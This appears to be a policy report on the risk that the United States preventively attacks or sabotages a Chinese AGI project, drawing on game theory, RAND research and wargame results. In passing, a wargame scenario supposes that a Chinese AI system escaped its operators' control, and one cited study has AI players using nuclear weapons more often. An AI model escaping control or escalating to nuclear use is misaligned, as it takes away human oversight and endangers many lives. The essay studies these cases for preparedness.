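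Cyber operations are an exception. Hackers have to break into a network long before they can sabotage it, and they may lose access whenever the owner fixes a flaw. An organization that has spent months getting into a Chinese laboratory's network would have a reason to recommend acting while it still can. It would also offer the president something close to Kennedy's anonymous airplane. A corrupted training run might look like an engineering mistake, so approving the sabotage could feel much less like starting a war. Because so few people would know about the plan, someone like Robert Johnson would have less chance to explain why it was a bad idea.

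## How could these assumptions become a case for preventive attack?

A president could decide on a preventive attack even if he did not want war, distrusted his generals' forecasts and was content to live with China as it is now. If he believed that China was about to become much stronger, he would have to ask how it would use that strength, and no promise from Beijing could settle the question. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Combined with the five assumptions about AI, it can turn alarm about a Chinese breakthrough into an argument for attacking while the United States still has the advantage.

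### Why a weakening state might fight now

War is so destructive that two governments should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, explained in 1995 why they may fail to reach one even when both are rational and know each other's strength.

In a simple example, two countries, A and B, are quarreling over something worth 100 points. A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever won. On average, war would leave A with 60 points and B with 20. A deal that gave A 65 points and B 35 would be better for both.

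But B is growing stronger, and next year B will have the 70 percent chance of winning. It could then expect 60 points from a war, so it would no longer accept 35, and A would get at most 40. B may sincerely offer A 65 points today, but nobody can make it honor the deal next year, so A fights now, while it can still expect 60 points from a war.

In this example, fighting makes sense for A only because the shift in power, worth 40 points, is larger than the war's total damage to the two countries, which is 20 points. A nuclear war could do more damage than everything in dispute is worth, and then no shift in power would be large enough to justify it.

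AI makes the commitment problem worse in one respect. China could promise never to use AGI to threaten the United States, but it could break a promise about software without building a missile or moving a ship, so Washington might not notice until it was too late.

### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this reasoning to AGI in a working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Based on four variables, they conclude that a preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in full in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

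The first factor is the expected shift in the balance of power. Burdette and Demelash think the risk of attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to get it will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Militaries adopted earlier technologies slowly, which suggests that AI will spread slowly too, with cyber operations the most likely exception.

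Burdette and Demelash also consider whether an attack would work. If AGI requires ever larger data centers, a few sites could be critical to a national effort, and destroying them might look like a solution. They recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers so that no country depends on a few vulnerable sites.

The third variable is the harm that would result from an attack. The worst possible result is a general war, which could bring about the disaster the attack was supposed to prevent. Leaders would therefore have to believe they could use force and still keep the conflict limited.

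Last, Burdette and Demelash ask whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They count excessive demands by a stronger rival as conflict, along with armed conflict. This makes it easier to assume that conflict is inevitable, because a president could expect China to use AGI for blackmail even while being sure that it would never attack the United States.

Burdette and Demelash write that if leaders held the most alarming view on all four points, they "might roll the iron dice". The phrase recalls the German chancellor's words when his country went to war in 1914.

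Their most surprising finding is that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One good reason to think so is that a government that already has AGI knows what it can do, while a government trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. Another is that the owner might use its AGI to plan the attack. Since the United States is ahead, winning the race might make it more tempted to use force, and the most dangerous "Chinese breakthrough" might be one in which China reaches AGI second and threatens an American monopoly.

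Clark points out a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems obviously right, but leaders who are convinced are more likely to consider an attack.

### A worked example

A simple formula can combine these considerations. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, not a method that any government is known to use. A strike on a Chinese AI project looks worthwhile if:

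**q × d × s × L > C × (1 − w)**

- **q** is the chance that China reaches advanced AI first.
- **d** is the chance that being first is decisive.
- **s** is the chance that a strike prevents it.
- **L** is the loss to the United States if China gains a decisive lead.
- **C** is the cost of a war.
- **w** is the chance that war comes anyway.

The left side is the loss a strike could be expected to prevent. The right side is the harm from war, reduced for officials who think war would come sooner or later anyway. In every row below, q is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 20.

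| What the official believes | d | s | w | Loss avoided | Cost counted | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being first probably isn't decisive | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 20 | No |
| Being first probably is decisive | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 12 | 20 | No |
| It is decisive, and a strike would probably work | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 24 | 20 | Yes |
| It is decisive, and war is as likely as not anyway | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | Yes |

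In the second row, the official is eight times as worried about losing the race as in the first, but he still has no case for an attack. To have one, he must also believe either that the attack would work or that he can't avoid a war.

Each of the five assumptions affects the calculation differently:

1. If AI competition is a race with a winner, the loser can never catch up, so L rises.
2. If being first is decisive, d rises. Delaney argues that the size of the gap between the two countries matters more than who crosses a threshold first, which would keep d low as long as each stays close behind the other.
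3. Reading the rival at its worst raises q when officials apply it to China's abilities, and L when they apply it to China's aims.
4. If delay is more dangerous than error, officials will act on an early, unchecked estimate of China's progress. The main effect is a higher q.
5. If war is likely anyway, w rises.

None of the five assumptions affects s or C, so an official could hold them all and still oppose an attack because he expected it to fail or to cost too much. But if he thinks the cost of a war would be fairly low, the assumptions alone can make the case for one. In the second row, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the loss avoided to 21.6, just above the cost.

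Setting C at 20 means that a war with China would be only a fifth as bad as losing the race, which is optimistic. If the war were equally bad, C would be 100. The left side can't exceed 100, so no degree of alarm about AI would justify an attack as long as w stayed at zero. But if the official were 90 percent sure that war was coming, he would count only 10 of those 100 points, and the 12 points in the second row would be enough to justify an attack. Belief in an inevitable war is therefore the most dangerous of the five assumptions, because it is the only one that would lead him to discount the harm of even a catastrophic war.

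The formula compares a strike only with doing nothing, although Washington could also negotiate, steal the Chinese model or prepare its defenses. Suppose the measures Frelinger and Mueller recommend, such as backup power and isolated networks, cut the chance that a Chinese lead is decisive from 0.8 to 0.4. The loss avoided in the third row then falls from 24 to 12, and the formula no longer supports an attack.

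The case for preventive attack also treats a delay as permanent prevention, and assumes that a later war would be no worse than a war now. An attack could make a later war more likely by turning China from a competitor for the lead into an enemy seeking revenge. The case also leaves out the deaths of Chinese civilians, the reaction of allies, the illegality of most preventive attacks, and the danger that the United States would lose control of its own AGI, which a strike on China would not reduce.

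The numbers are the weakest part, because nobody knows q or d even to within a factor of two. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the summary of a paper about preventive action, says such uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger they can't measure.

### Would a Chinese AGI be decisive against a nuclear power?

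Fearon returned to the subject in a paper for the 2025 collection that RAND published with Perry World House. He argues that d is very low, at least if "decisive" means being able to conquer or dominate a nuclear-armed country.

He starts with North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, he argues, the bigger and stronger side usually won a conflict between major powers. Now a conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. By this reasoning, even if AGI made China enormously rich, it still couldn't safely invade the United States.

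To change this, AGI would have to let its owner either destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test, so even a very capable AI couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success. A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons would probably disable them only temporarily.

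The defender could also make the task harder. It could add decoys, cut its control systems off from outside networks, or choose routes at random, which no AI could predict. If AI could detect submarines throughout the oceans, the United States could move missile submarines into Lake Superior. A desperate country facing a perfect missile defense might even smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities. Fearon admits that this arms race would be dangerous and expensive.

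People who worry more about superintelligence reject the premise. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford summarizes their view that the first country to build it might gain such an advantage that even nuclear-armed rivals couldn't seriously resist. Fearon replies that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy makes sense except destroying all AI research everywhere, including one's own, because a government couldn't trust even its own leaders with such power. This is a strong objection to using superintelligence as a reason to race. It is weaker evidence that nuclear deterrence would survive, since an AI might fall far short of unlimited power and still find a way around deterrence that nobody has thought of. Fearon himself makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds.

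He also allows for smaller losses. AI that improved targeting could help China disable US forces in the western Pacific early in an invasion of Taiwan. Losing Taiwan would be a serious defeat but a smaller L than losing American independence, and the United States could reduce the danger by dispersing its own missiles.

Fearon concludes that the fear of China reaching AGI first doesn't justify extreme measures. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and he thinks Washington and Beijing may share an interest in preventing this.

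Karl Mueller points out in the same RAND collection that a president will act on what he believes about AGI, whether or not Fearon is right. Fearon's argument can prevent a war only if officials accept it before a crisis.

### Could an attack stop a Chinese project?

The attacker would first have to find the right target. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that anyone can tell from outward signs alone whether computing power is being used for civilian or military purposes.

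China could also spread the work over many sites. This is harder during training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange data and work best close together. After training, engineers can run copies of the model in ordinary data centers across the country.

Copying is a bigger obstacle. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. If China kept ten copies in different places, and an attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all ten about 35 percent of the time. The weights are of little use without chips to run them, so an attack on the chips could still limit how much work the model did, but China would not have to train the model again if any copy survived.

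An attack before the end of training would do more damage than a later one, though engineers regularly save copies of an unfinished model and could resume the work elsewhere. An earlier attack would also rest on weaker evidence that the project would ever have succeeded. A president who waited until he was more certain of the danger would have less chance of stopping it.

China could also rebuild, because its researchers would still know how to do the work. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret nuclear program. China's chip shortage would slow the rebuilding, so an attack would be more useful than one against a country with plenty of chips.

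The chances of overcoming these obstacles multiply. For example, a 60 percent chance of finding the right sites, a 90 percent chance of destroying them (the easiest part) and a 50 percent chance that China couldn't soon resume elsewhere would give an s of 27 percent, close to the lower figure in the table.

### The attacks on data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that a state would treat commercial data centers as military targets, and that a country with missiles or drones can damage them if they are within range and poorly defended.

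That evidence is mainly relevant to the 90 percent figure. The Gulf attacks do not show that bombing can stop an AI project, because Amazon's customers use such sites for ordinary computing, from banking to websites, and a cloud company can move much of this work to other countries. Iran also did not need to find a secret project or decide which model was dangerous.

The political situation was also different. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to weigh the risks of starting one. The two host countries are close to Iran and have no nuclear weapons. An American president would be attacking sites deep inside a nuclear power with strong air defenses, probably in peacetime. Iran's attacks are a better argument for protecting American data centers abroad than for bombing Chinese ones.

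### What would China do in response?

A conventional strike on a data center would not necessarily lead to nuclear war. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and it could instead retaliate by bombing American bases, attacking American data centers or shutting down parts of the US power grid. A president who wanted to strike might therefore assume the conflict would stay limited.

Fearon's auction suggests this would be a bad bet. China would be defending its own territory, while the United States would be trying to prevent something that might never happen. Chinese leaders would probably care more and accept more risk. They might also mistake a raid on computing centers for the start of an attack on their military command or nuclear forces. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about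 to attack.

Nuclear weapons therefore weaken the case for preventive attack. They limit what China could do to the United States with AGI, which lowers d and L, and they raise C far above what it was in 1964, when President Johnson decided against a unilateral attack on China.

### Sabotage compared with strikes

The formula assumes that any attack leads to war. That is reasonable for bombing, but covert sabotage might go undiscovered, or China might choose to ignore it. Suppose sabotage has only a 10 percent chance of stopping the project and the same chance of causing a war. With q at 0.5 and d at 0.8, the expected loss avoided is 4, and the expected loss from war is a tenth of 20, or 2. Sabotage therefore passes the test even though it would probably not stop the project, while a strike with a 30 percent chance of stopping it fails the test because the formula treats war as certain.

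Mueller describes the same problem from the defender's side. Making an attack likely to fail deters it only if the attacker would lose something by trying. If the attacker would lose almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success may justify the attempt.

But governments seldom sabotage a project only once. If ten separate operations each had a 10 percent chance of causing a war, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65 percent. An official who approved them one at a time might never notice how much risk he had accepted.

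The other country can reason the same way. In a hypothetical game, the United States and China each choose whether to sabotage the other's AI project. If neither does, each gets 3 points. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. Each country gains a point by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does, so both choose it and get 2 points instead of the 3 they would have had if neither did.

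RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the choice between racing and cooperating as a prisoner's dilemma, a problem that RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. In the paper's version, each country fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive lead.

The outcome depends on the payoffs. If every act of sabotage also carried risks that lowered the saboteur's payoff by 2 points, a country would do better to refrain whatever its rival did. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes a series of games about the race, finally adding the dangers of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, and finds that these accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. Such models can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they help identify what would have to change.

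Sabotage and strikes also differ in what China could learn from them. A bombing is easy to attribute, so China would know whom to punish and might understand what Washington wanted it to stop. Secret sabotage is harder to attribute, which lowers the risk of immediate retaliation but also makes it a poor warning. It could also damage relations by accident. Fearon notes that when a computer system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy or an ordinary fault is to blame. Once Chinese leaders expected American sabotage, they might blame Washington for a failed training run that their own engineers had caused.

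The five assumptions support sabotage more readily than bombing, because sabotage appears to take few resources and to be easy to deny. It is still risky, because if China discovered the sabotage and retaliated, a president who never intended to start a war would have to decide whether to back down or escalate.

### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three strategies, and each changes a different part of the calculation. They apply to both countries, since China might also want to deter an American attack.

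A government can lower s by protecting its AI projects with defenses, concealment and spare capacity. These measures are expensive and may slow its research, and the attacker can still look for whatever they leave unprotected. Mueller notes that the same defensive reasoning can lead a government to attack the rival's weapons first.

It can threaten retaliation, which raises C. He thinks threatening to damage only the attacker's AI industry would probably not be enough. Threats also work badly against sabotage if the victim can't prove who did it.

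A government can also reassure its rival through steps such as being more open about its projects or agreeing to share technology. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Reassurance lowers a rival's estimates of L and w, but the commitment problem returns, because a country that expects to be weaker next year has little reason to trust a promise about next year. Sharing technology is more convincing than a promise because the weaker country receives something before the balance shifts. However, the United States would then be giving China some of the capabilities it is trying to withhold.

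Brundage adds that force might still have a role in enforcing an agreement. If both countries had accepted specific safety standards, each would know what to avoid when threatened with action against violations. Without such standards, each would have to guess which AI advance the other would treat as a reason to attack.

Chinese leaders may need less deterring than Americans assume. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy it and put it to better use. If so, an attack on American laboratories would destroy research they hoped to exploit. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. American officials could similarly choose to copy a Chinese breakthrough instead of attacking, but only if they had stopped believing that being first is decisive.

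## What have officials and experts chosen in exercises about Chinese AI?

Players have mostly chosen to speed up American AI, spy on the Chinese project or sabotage it. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead gave bolder advice, while those who worried more about AI safety were more interested in reaching an understanding with China. The published accounts report no decision to bomb a Chinese data center. This is weak evidence of restraint, because many of the exercises lasted only two hours and their designers were mostly studying other questions.

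### Two Moonshots

RAND has run more of these exercises than any other institute discussed here. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has held hundreds of simulations. The center's first published report, in October 2025, covered six runs of Two Moonshots, the exercise about a $200 billion Chinese program to reach AGI within a year. Players discussed options that their fictional staffs had prepared, then recommended one to the president. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

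The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. A budget of $200 billion would buy many chips and power plants, but nobody knows whether that is enough to produce AGI in a year. Players argued about what was holding AI companies back. They often proposed more investment, looser energy regulation, and access for American laboratories to sensitive or even classified data. All three would speed up American AI development without interfering with the Chinese project.

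Beyond that, their advice depended on what they feared most. Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Players who put safety first were willing to give up some of the US advantage to reach an "entente" with China, an understanding between rivals that stops short of an alliance.

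Similarly, players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage supported a more aggressive response and were more willing to consider steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also recognized that their plans would mean "short-circuiting" the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because other departments get a chance to object. In 1963, Robert Johnson had time to write his study of why a Chinese bomb would change little because of those procedures.

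"Aggressive" need not mean violent here, since it could describe a crash program at home, tighter export controls or the secret sabotage of a Chinese laboratory. The findings RAND highlights include no proposal for an armed attack. RAND's summary also doesn't give the number of players in each camp, so the split could have been even or come from a few outspoken people.

The link between belief and advice is also hard to interpret because the players held their beliefs before the exercise. Players who already favored confronting China may have been more inclined to assume that being first is decisive. Researchers could test whether the belief itself changes the advice by telling half the groups that experts expect an AGI lead to last ten years, and the other half that experts expect it to last six months. If the first half gave much more aggressive advice, the belief would be the likely cause.

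The players' definitions of AGI also mattered, because they determined how much time seemed to be left. Two advisers could read the same intelligence report and disagree about whether there was an emergency. If one thinks of AGI as software that can do most office work, he can wait for better intelligence, because China would need years to turn that software into military power. If the other thinks of AGI as a system that can rapidly improve itself, she may believe the government has only weeks.

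Players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting lead. This was sensible, since much of their advice depended on the answer, but the answer might not be available in time. Economists and historians still argue about how much countries gained from being first with older technologies, despite decades of evidence.

Going faster also has drawbacks that are easy to miss in a crisis about China, and speed looked like a much less obvious answer when the crisis began with American workers. In a separate set of 26 games about AI's effects on jobs and the economy, RAND researchers found that players were stuck on the same choice between adopting AI quickly to keep up with China, which could worsen unrest at home, and slowing down, which could mean losing ground abroad. The players were former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and policy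 experts from the United States, Europe and Asia.

### Cyber Surprise

The scenario in RAND's Cyber Surprise, published in March 2026, is closer to the military breakthrough that officials fear. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an issue of the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, describes six sessions held in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. They again had to advise the president.

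The crisis starts when US intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyze, write and repair software. As China begins to use it, American spies lose access to Chinese networks they have been inside for years, because the system is fixing the flaws they relied on.

Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Others disrupt Taiwan just before a major typhoon, which threatens its chip production and communications. The evidence points to China but isn't conclusive. The Chinese government may have ordered the attacks, LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be taking advantage of the confusion.

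Many players wanted to act aggressively, by sabotaging LING MAO or by using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others suggested intelligence operations to get hold of the model, much as Jacob Stokes of CNAS later recommended. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a permanent shift in the balance of power, and some thought that danger justified risking Chinese retaliation.

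These proposals are forms of coercion and espionage. The newsletter mentions no proposal for a military strike, but a short summary could easily leave one out. It says "many" players argued for sabotage but gives no vote count, and players arguing for sabotage is different from six committees recommending it to a president.

China's first move in this scenario is to repair its own software, a defensive step that harms nobody and that American officials regularly urge American companies to take. It alarmed the players because it would end an advantage the United States already had. Chinese officials would presumably be alarmed too if an American model began to close off their access to US pipelines and power grids, and they might also be tempted to use that access while they still had it.

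The longer the president waits, the more access American hackers lose. For example, suppose they have access to 100 important Chinese networks and LING MAO shuts them out of ten a day. If an adviser wants five more days to find out who attacked the banks, the president has to give up half of that access. The president faces this deadline because the American tools are losing access, and would face it even if China had no plans to attack anyone.

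But the players lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO, the system they wanted to sabotage, could do or how far comparable American models had progressed. If LING MAO had escaped Chinese control, sabotaging it might have helped both countries, but Beijing would have needed to know what Washington was doing and why. If a third party was responsible, sabotage would have punished the wrong country. So under two of the three possible explanations, calling Beijing would have been at least as useful as attacking.

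Players often asked for advance plans for protecting infrastructure, limiting economic damage and working with allies. Such plans would help against cyberattacks from any source. They could also give a president alternatives to retaliation in the first few hours.

An earlier and much larger experiment suggests that confidence may be more dangerous than uncertainty. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports on games with 580 players. Some teams had a secret way to hack the rival's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems might be vulnerable. Teams that trusted their own cyberweapon too much planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, while fear of being hacked did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first.

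That finding fits one half of Cyber Surprise better than the other. The players were afraid, but they still had access to Chinese networks, and their boldest proposals relied on it. A government without that access might have been just as frightened but spent the week on defense. If so, the US lead in hacking could make an American president more willing to act, even though it makes a Chinese surprise less likely.

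### Exercises in which China attacks first

Several other exercises begin with a Chinese attack, so the United States is already retaliating or defending itself. These exercises show how players choose between visible force and quieter measures, but they show little about preventive attack.

RAND researchers ran seven Societal Warfare games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China uses an online influence campaign to inflame American anger about jobs lost to AI and about AI's dangers, then physically attacks computing sites. This closely resembles the kind of attack on an American AI project that MAIM envisages, except that ordinary protests help conceal it.

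Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart quickly enough to respond. They thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might not be enough. The recommendations include export controls, joint action with allies to identify attackers, "asymmetric response options" and clearer plans for escalation. An asymmetric response hits the opponent somewhere other than where it attacked, and could be anything from freezing bank accounts to sinking a ship. The games led to calls for stronger options but did not settle how strong they should be.

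Members of Congress faced a more familiar crisis on July 21, 2026, in a game that CSIS hosted for the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that the players had to respond to AI-backed attacks on the transport networks that the military would need to send forces to Taiwan. The House Committee on Homeland Security said the exercise also addressed what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. An AI agent, trained on public information about American and Chinese cyber strategy, simulated the attacks.

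In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, China begins a huge military exercise around Taiwan, and US officials can't tell whether it is a threat, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Hackers, probably Chinese, then attack American ports, railways and airports. Some attacks cause immediate disruption, while others appear designed to keep access for later. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that own them, and whether moving US forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

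The last of these is a choice between deterrence and restraint. Sending ships might convince Beijing that an invasion would fail, or it might convince Chinese commanders that they had to attack before the ships arrived. Press accounts describe the decisions the lawmakers faced but not the ones they made, because the organizers sent reporters out to let the lawmakers speak freely.

Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, concluded from the game that "China is no longer months behind us in AI development" and called for a "decisive American lead". But the designers had assumed that China would have a very capable AI, so the game could not show that it did. Tests that the US and British governments published the same week found that the best American models were still well ahead of China's Kimi K3 at hacking. CSIS's commentary on that month's events put more emphasis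 on improving US cyber defenses, which would be useful whether China was ahead or behind.

Public opinion could push a government from secret measures to visible ones. A report republished on the website The Republic of Agora (2025) describes three games about deadly cyberattacks, one with China as the attacker. AI played no part in the scenario. Players wanted to retaliate without starting a full-scale war, but they disagreed about whether Americans would need to see a sharp response. One thought they would, because if the response was a covert cyberattack, "Nobody's gonna know about it." By this reasoning, sabotage that is attractive before an attack because it is secret would not satisfy the public after one.

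The players also had trouble deciding what a proportionate response would be. If hackers shut down a hospital's power and patients die, a missile strike on the hackers' office might kill a similar number of people. American officials might consider the two equal, but China might see the hack as a computer intrusion and the strike as an act of war. In the game with China, players were eager to leave recovery at home to domestic agencies. This may be because people playing national security officials tend to look for a foreign policy problem to solve.

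### Exercises in which rivals can respond

In most of the exercises above, the designers decided what China would do, but in Intelligence Rising the players make the rivals' decisions. Teams represent governments and technology companies, including American and Chinese ones, and compete to develop advanced AI over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and their colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years.

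Facilitators repeatedly saw races make the simulated world less stable. They also saw players negotiate international agreements, but these came under strain because the players still had incentives to compete. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a leader that could not protect its models could lose its lead if they were stolen. Good outcomes usually required coordination between players who had started as competitors.

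Intelligence Rising therefore gives a more hopeful picture of talks than Cyber Surprise does, perhaps because its players had someone to negotiate with. In a two-hour crisis exercise, the facilitator supplies Beijing's answer to any approach, while sabotage at least feels like a decision. However, the findings from the 43 games rest on what facilitators noticed, not on a controlled comparison. Many players also took part to learn about AI risk, which may have made them readier to cooperate than a real cabinet would be.

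For *Algorithmic Stability* (2024), Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias of CSIS tried to isolate the effect of AI by running crisis games between two nuclear-armed rivals and varying what players knew about the other side's AI. What players knew made little difference to their strategies. They generally combined several kinds of pressure and tried to keep the crisis from escalating.

The result is reassuring, but it applies to a narrower problem than an AGI breakthrough. The rival in those games used AI to support its existing forces, and nobody told the players that the rival was about to gain a permanent lead. In Two Moonshots, the belief that a lead might be permanent was associated with more aggressive advice. Uncertainty about AI may be fairly harmless until players think that the first country to make a breakthrough will keep its lead permanently.

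*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes another RAND game, Breakwater, which deals directly with whether one competitor in the AI race would use cyberattacks or military force preventively to slow the other down. The researchers want to know what conditions lead to such an attack, how players' expectations about AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable as it develops.

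The questions closely follow the framework of Burdette and Demelash, who argued on theoretical grounds that a preventive war is unlikely. Breakwater could test that argument by changing one condition at a time. For example, players might refuse to attack when AI progress is slow but agree when they expect a breakthrough next year. RAND has presented what it learned from the early plays as "initial observations and hypotheses", so it is too early to use them to estimate how likely an attack is. The game is also about sabotage and attack, so players know from the start that these moves are expected, whereas real officials might never think of them or might dismiss them at once.

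### Why an exercise is weak evidence about a real decision

An exercise starts from the premise that there is a threat. Players may doubt parts of the story, as they did in Two Moonshots, but they can't conclude that nothing important has happened and end the exercise. A real president might do best to ignore a bad intelligence report, but players in an exercise built around that report have little reason to recommend ignoring it.

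The designers also influence what players choose through the options they offer. If the players' staffs present export controls, sabotage and a crash program, players are likely to choose among those three. For the group to choose joint inspections, a player would have to think of the idea, explain it and persuade the others within two hours. Adding an air strike to the list could make sabotage look moderate, even if nobody picked the air strike.

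Games also give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality", according to a commentary in the online magazine War on the Rocks. People who have set aside an afternoon to play the National Security Council want to do something, and no one will die or lose an election if their plan fails. Both factors probably make exercises look more aggressive than real governments are.

But the exercises may also understate how readily players would use force. A two-turn exercise ends before the players find out whether their sabotage succeeded, so it can't show whether they would have gone on to use armed force. That decision might come a month later, when the Chinese project was still running and Beijing had retaliated. By then a president would have a failure to explain and fewer mild options left.

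The groups are small and far from random. Six runs can show how people argue, but they are a poor guide to how often such groups would choose a given option. If 30 percent of such groups would recommend a military strike, there would still be about a 12 percent chance that none of the six did. The sessions also attract people who already take AGI seriously enough to spend time on it, and some of the participants in Cyber Surprise were RAND's own analysts.

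These exercises usually leave out China's decisions or have Americans make them. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a simulated Taiwan crisis run at George Mason University, the institute's staff played China. They may know the country well, but they can easily fall into mirror imaging, the assumption that the other side thinks like one's own. For example, an American playing a Chinese leader might accept a limited strike on a data center as a signal, when a real Chinese leader whose position depended on looking strong might not.

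Using AI players would allow more runs, but the extra runs would not help if the AI players did not behave like the people who make the decision. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares national security experts with language models in a fictional US-China crisis, reports that the US military once tried replacing human players with computer models. The computers played more "rationally" but also used nuclear weapons more often.

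RAND researcher Rich Girven described the purpose of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises have been useful for preparedness because they have shown that senior advisers would lack a way to check claims about AGI, a plan for dealing with the company that made one, and a way to tell a Chinese attack from an accident. A government could fix all three gaps before a crisis.

Exercises can also show whether a threat prevented an attack, which is hard to learn from history. When a threat works, no attack happens, and historians rarely learn whether the other side had ever intended one. Booth and Reddie (2026) point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that in a game, a researcher can watch a player prepare an attack, receive a threat and change her mind. They designed a game, Tantalus, to study cyber deterrence this way, with enough plays to analyze statistically.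 They note that states often can't tell whether an intruder in their network is spying, preparing for a later attack or about to strike. MAIM depends on governments interpreting each other's sabotage correctly, so a similar game could test it at no risk.

The exercise CNAS wants, on when the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, would be most informative if its designers did the same. They would need several teams, a Chinese team free to retaliate, and enough turns for a strike to fail.

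### Would officers choose differently from civilians?

No published results from these exercises compare serving officers with civilians. RAND's games have mixed former officials with researchers and business leaders, and a mixed group's final advice doesn't show which members argued for what. The exercises therefore don't test the theory that military training makes people favor striking first.

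Researchers could probably find enough players to compare officers with civilians. Girven reported 52 runs and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year, which at two hours a run is roughly 700 player slots. If 40 percent of officers and 20 percent of civilians favored sabotaging a Chinese AI project, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. That would take about a dozen games the size of RAND's.

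That figure assumes that players vote privately before they talk. Once discussion begins, one persuasive player can change a dozen votes, so the votes are no longer independent. Researchers studying the advice of whole committees would need about 80 of each kind to detect a difference of the same size.

*Artificial Instinct* compared people with machines, but its design would also suit such a comparison. A human security council and an AI one received the same scenario, instructions and updates, and the Chinese team answered each separately. A group of officers could easily replace the AI council. The two groups would need similar ages, seniority and knowledge of China and AI, because a difference between 55-year-old colonels and 30-year-old think-tank researchers might have nothing to do with military service. The organizers would also have to recruit officers from every service, since their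 views may depend on which one they belong to, as they did in 1954.

Each group should then receive one of two versions of the crisis at random, one in which an American attack would be preventive and one in which it would be preemptive. Scott Sagan's theory predicts that officers will be more eager than civilians to strike in the preventive version. Stephen Van Evera's later account predicts instead that officers will describe China as more dangerous than civilians do, but will be no more willing to attack it. Researchers would therefore have to ask the players separately how great they think the danger is and what they would do about it.

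## How has Washington responded to Chinese AI advances so far?

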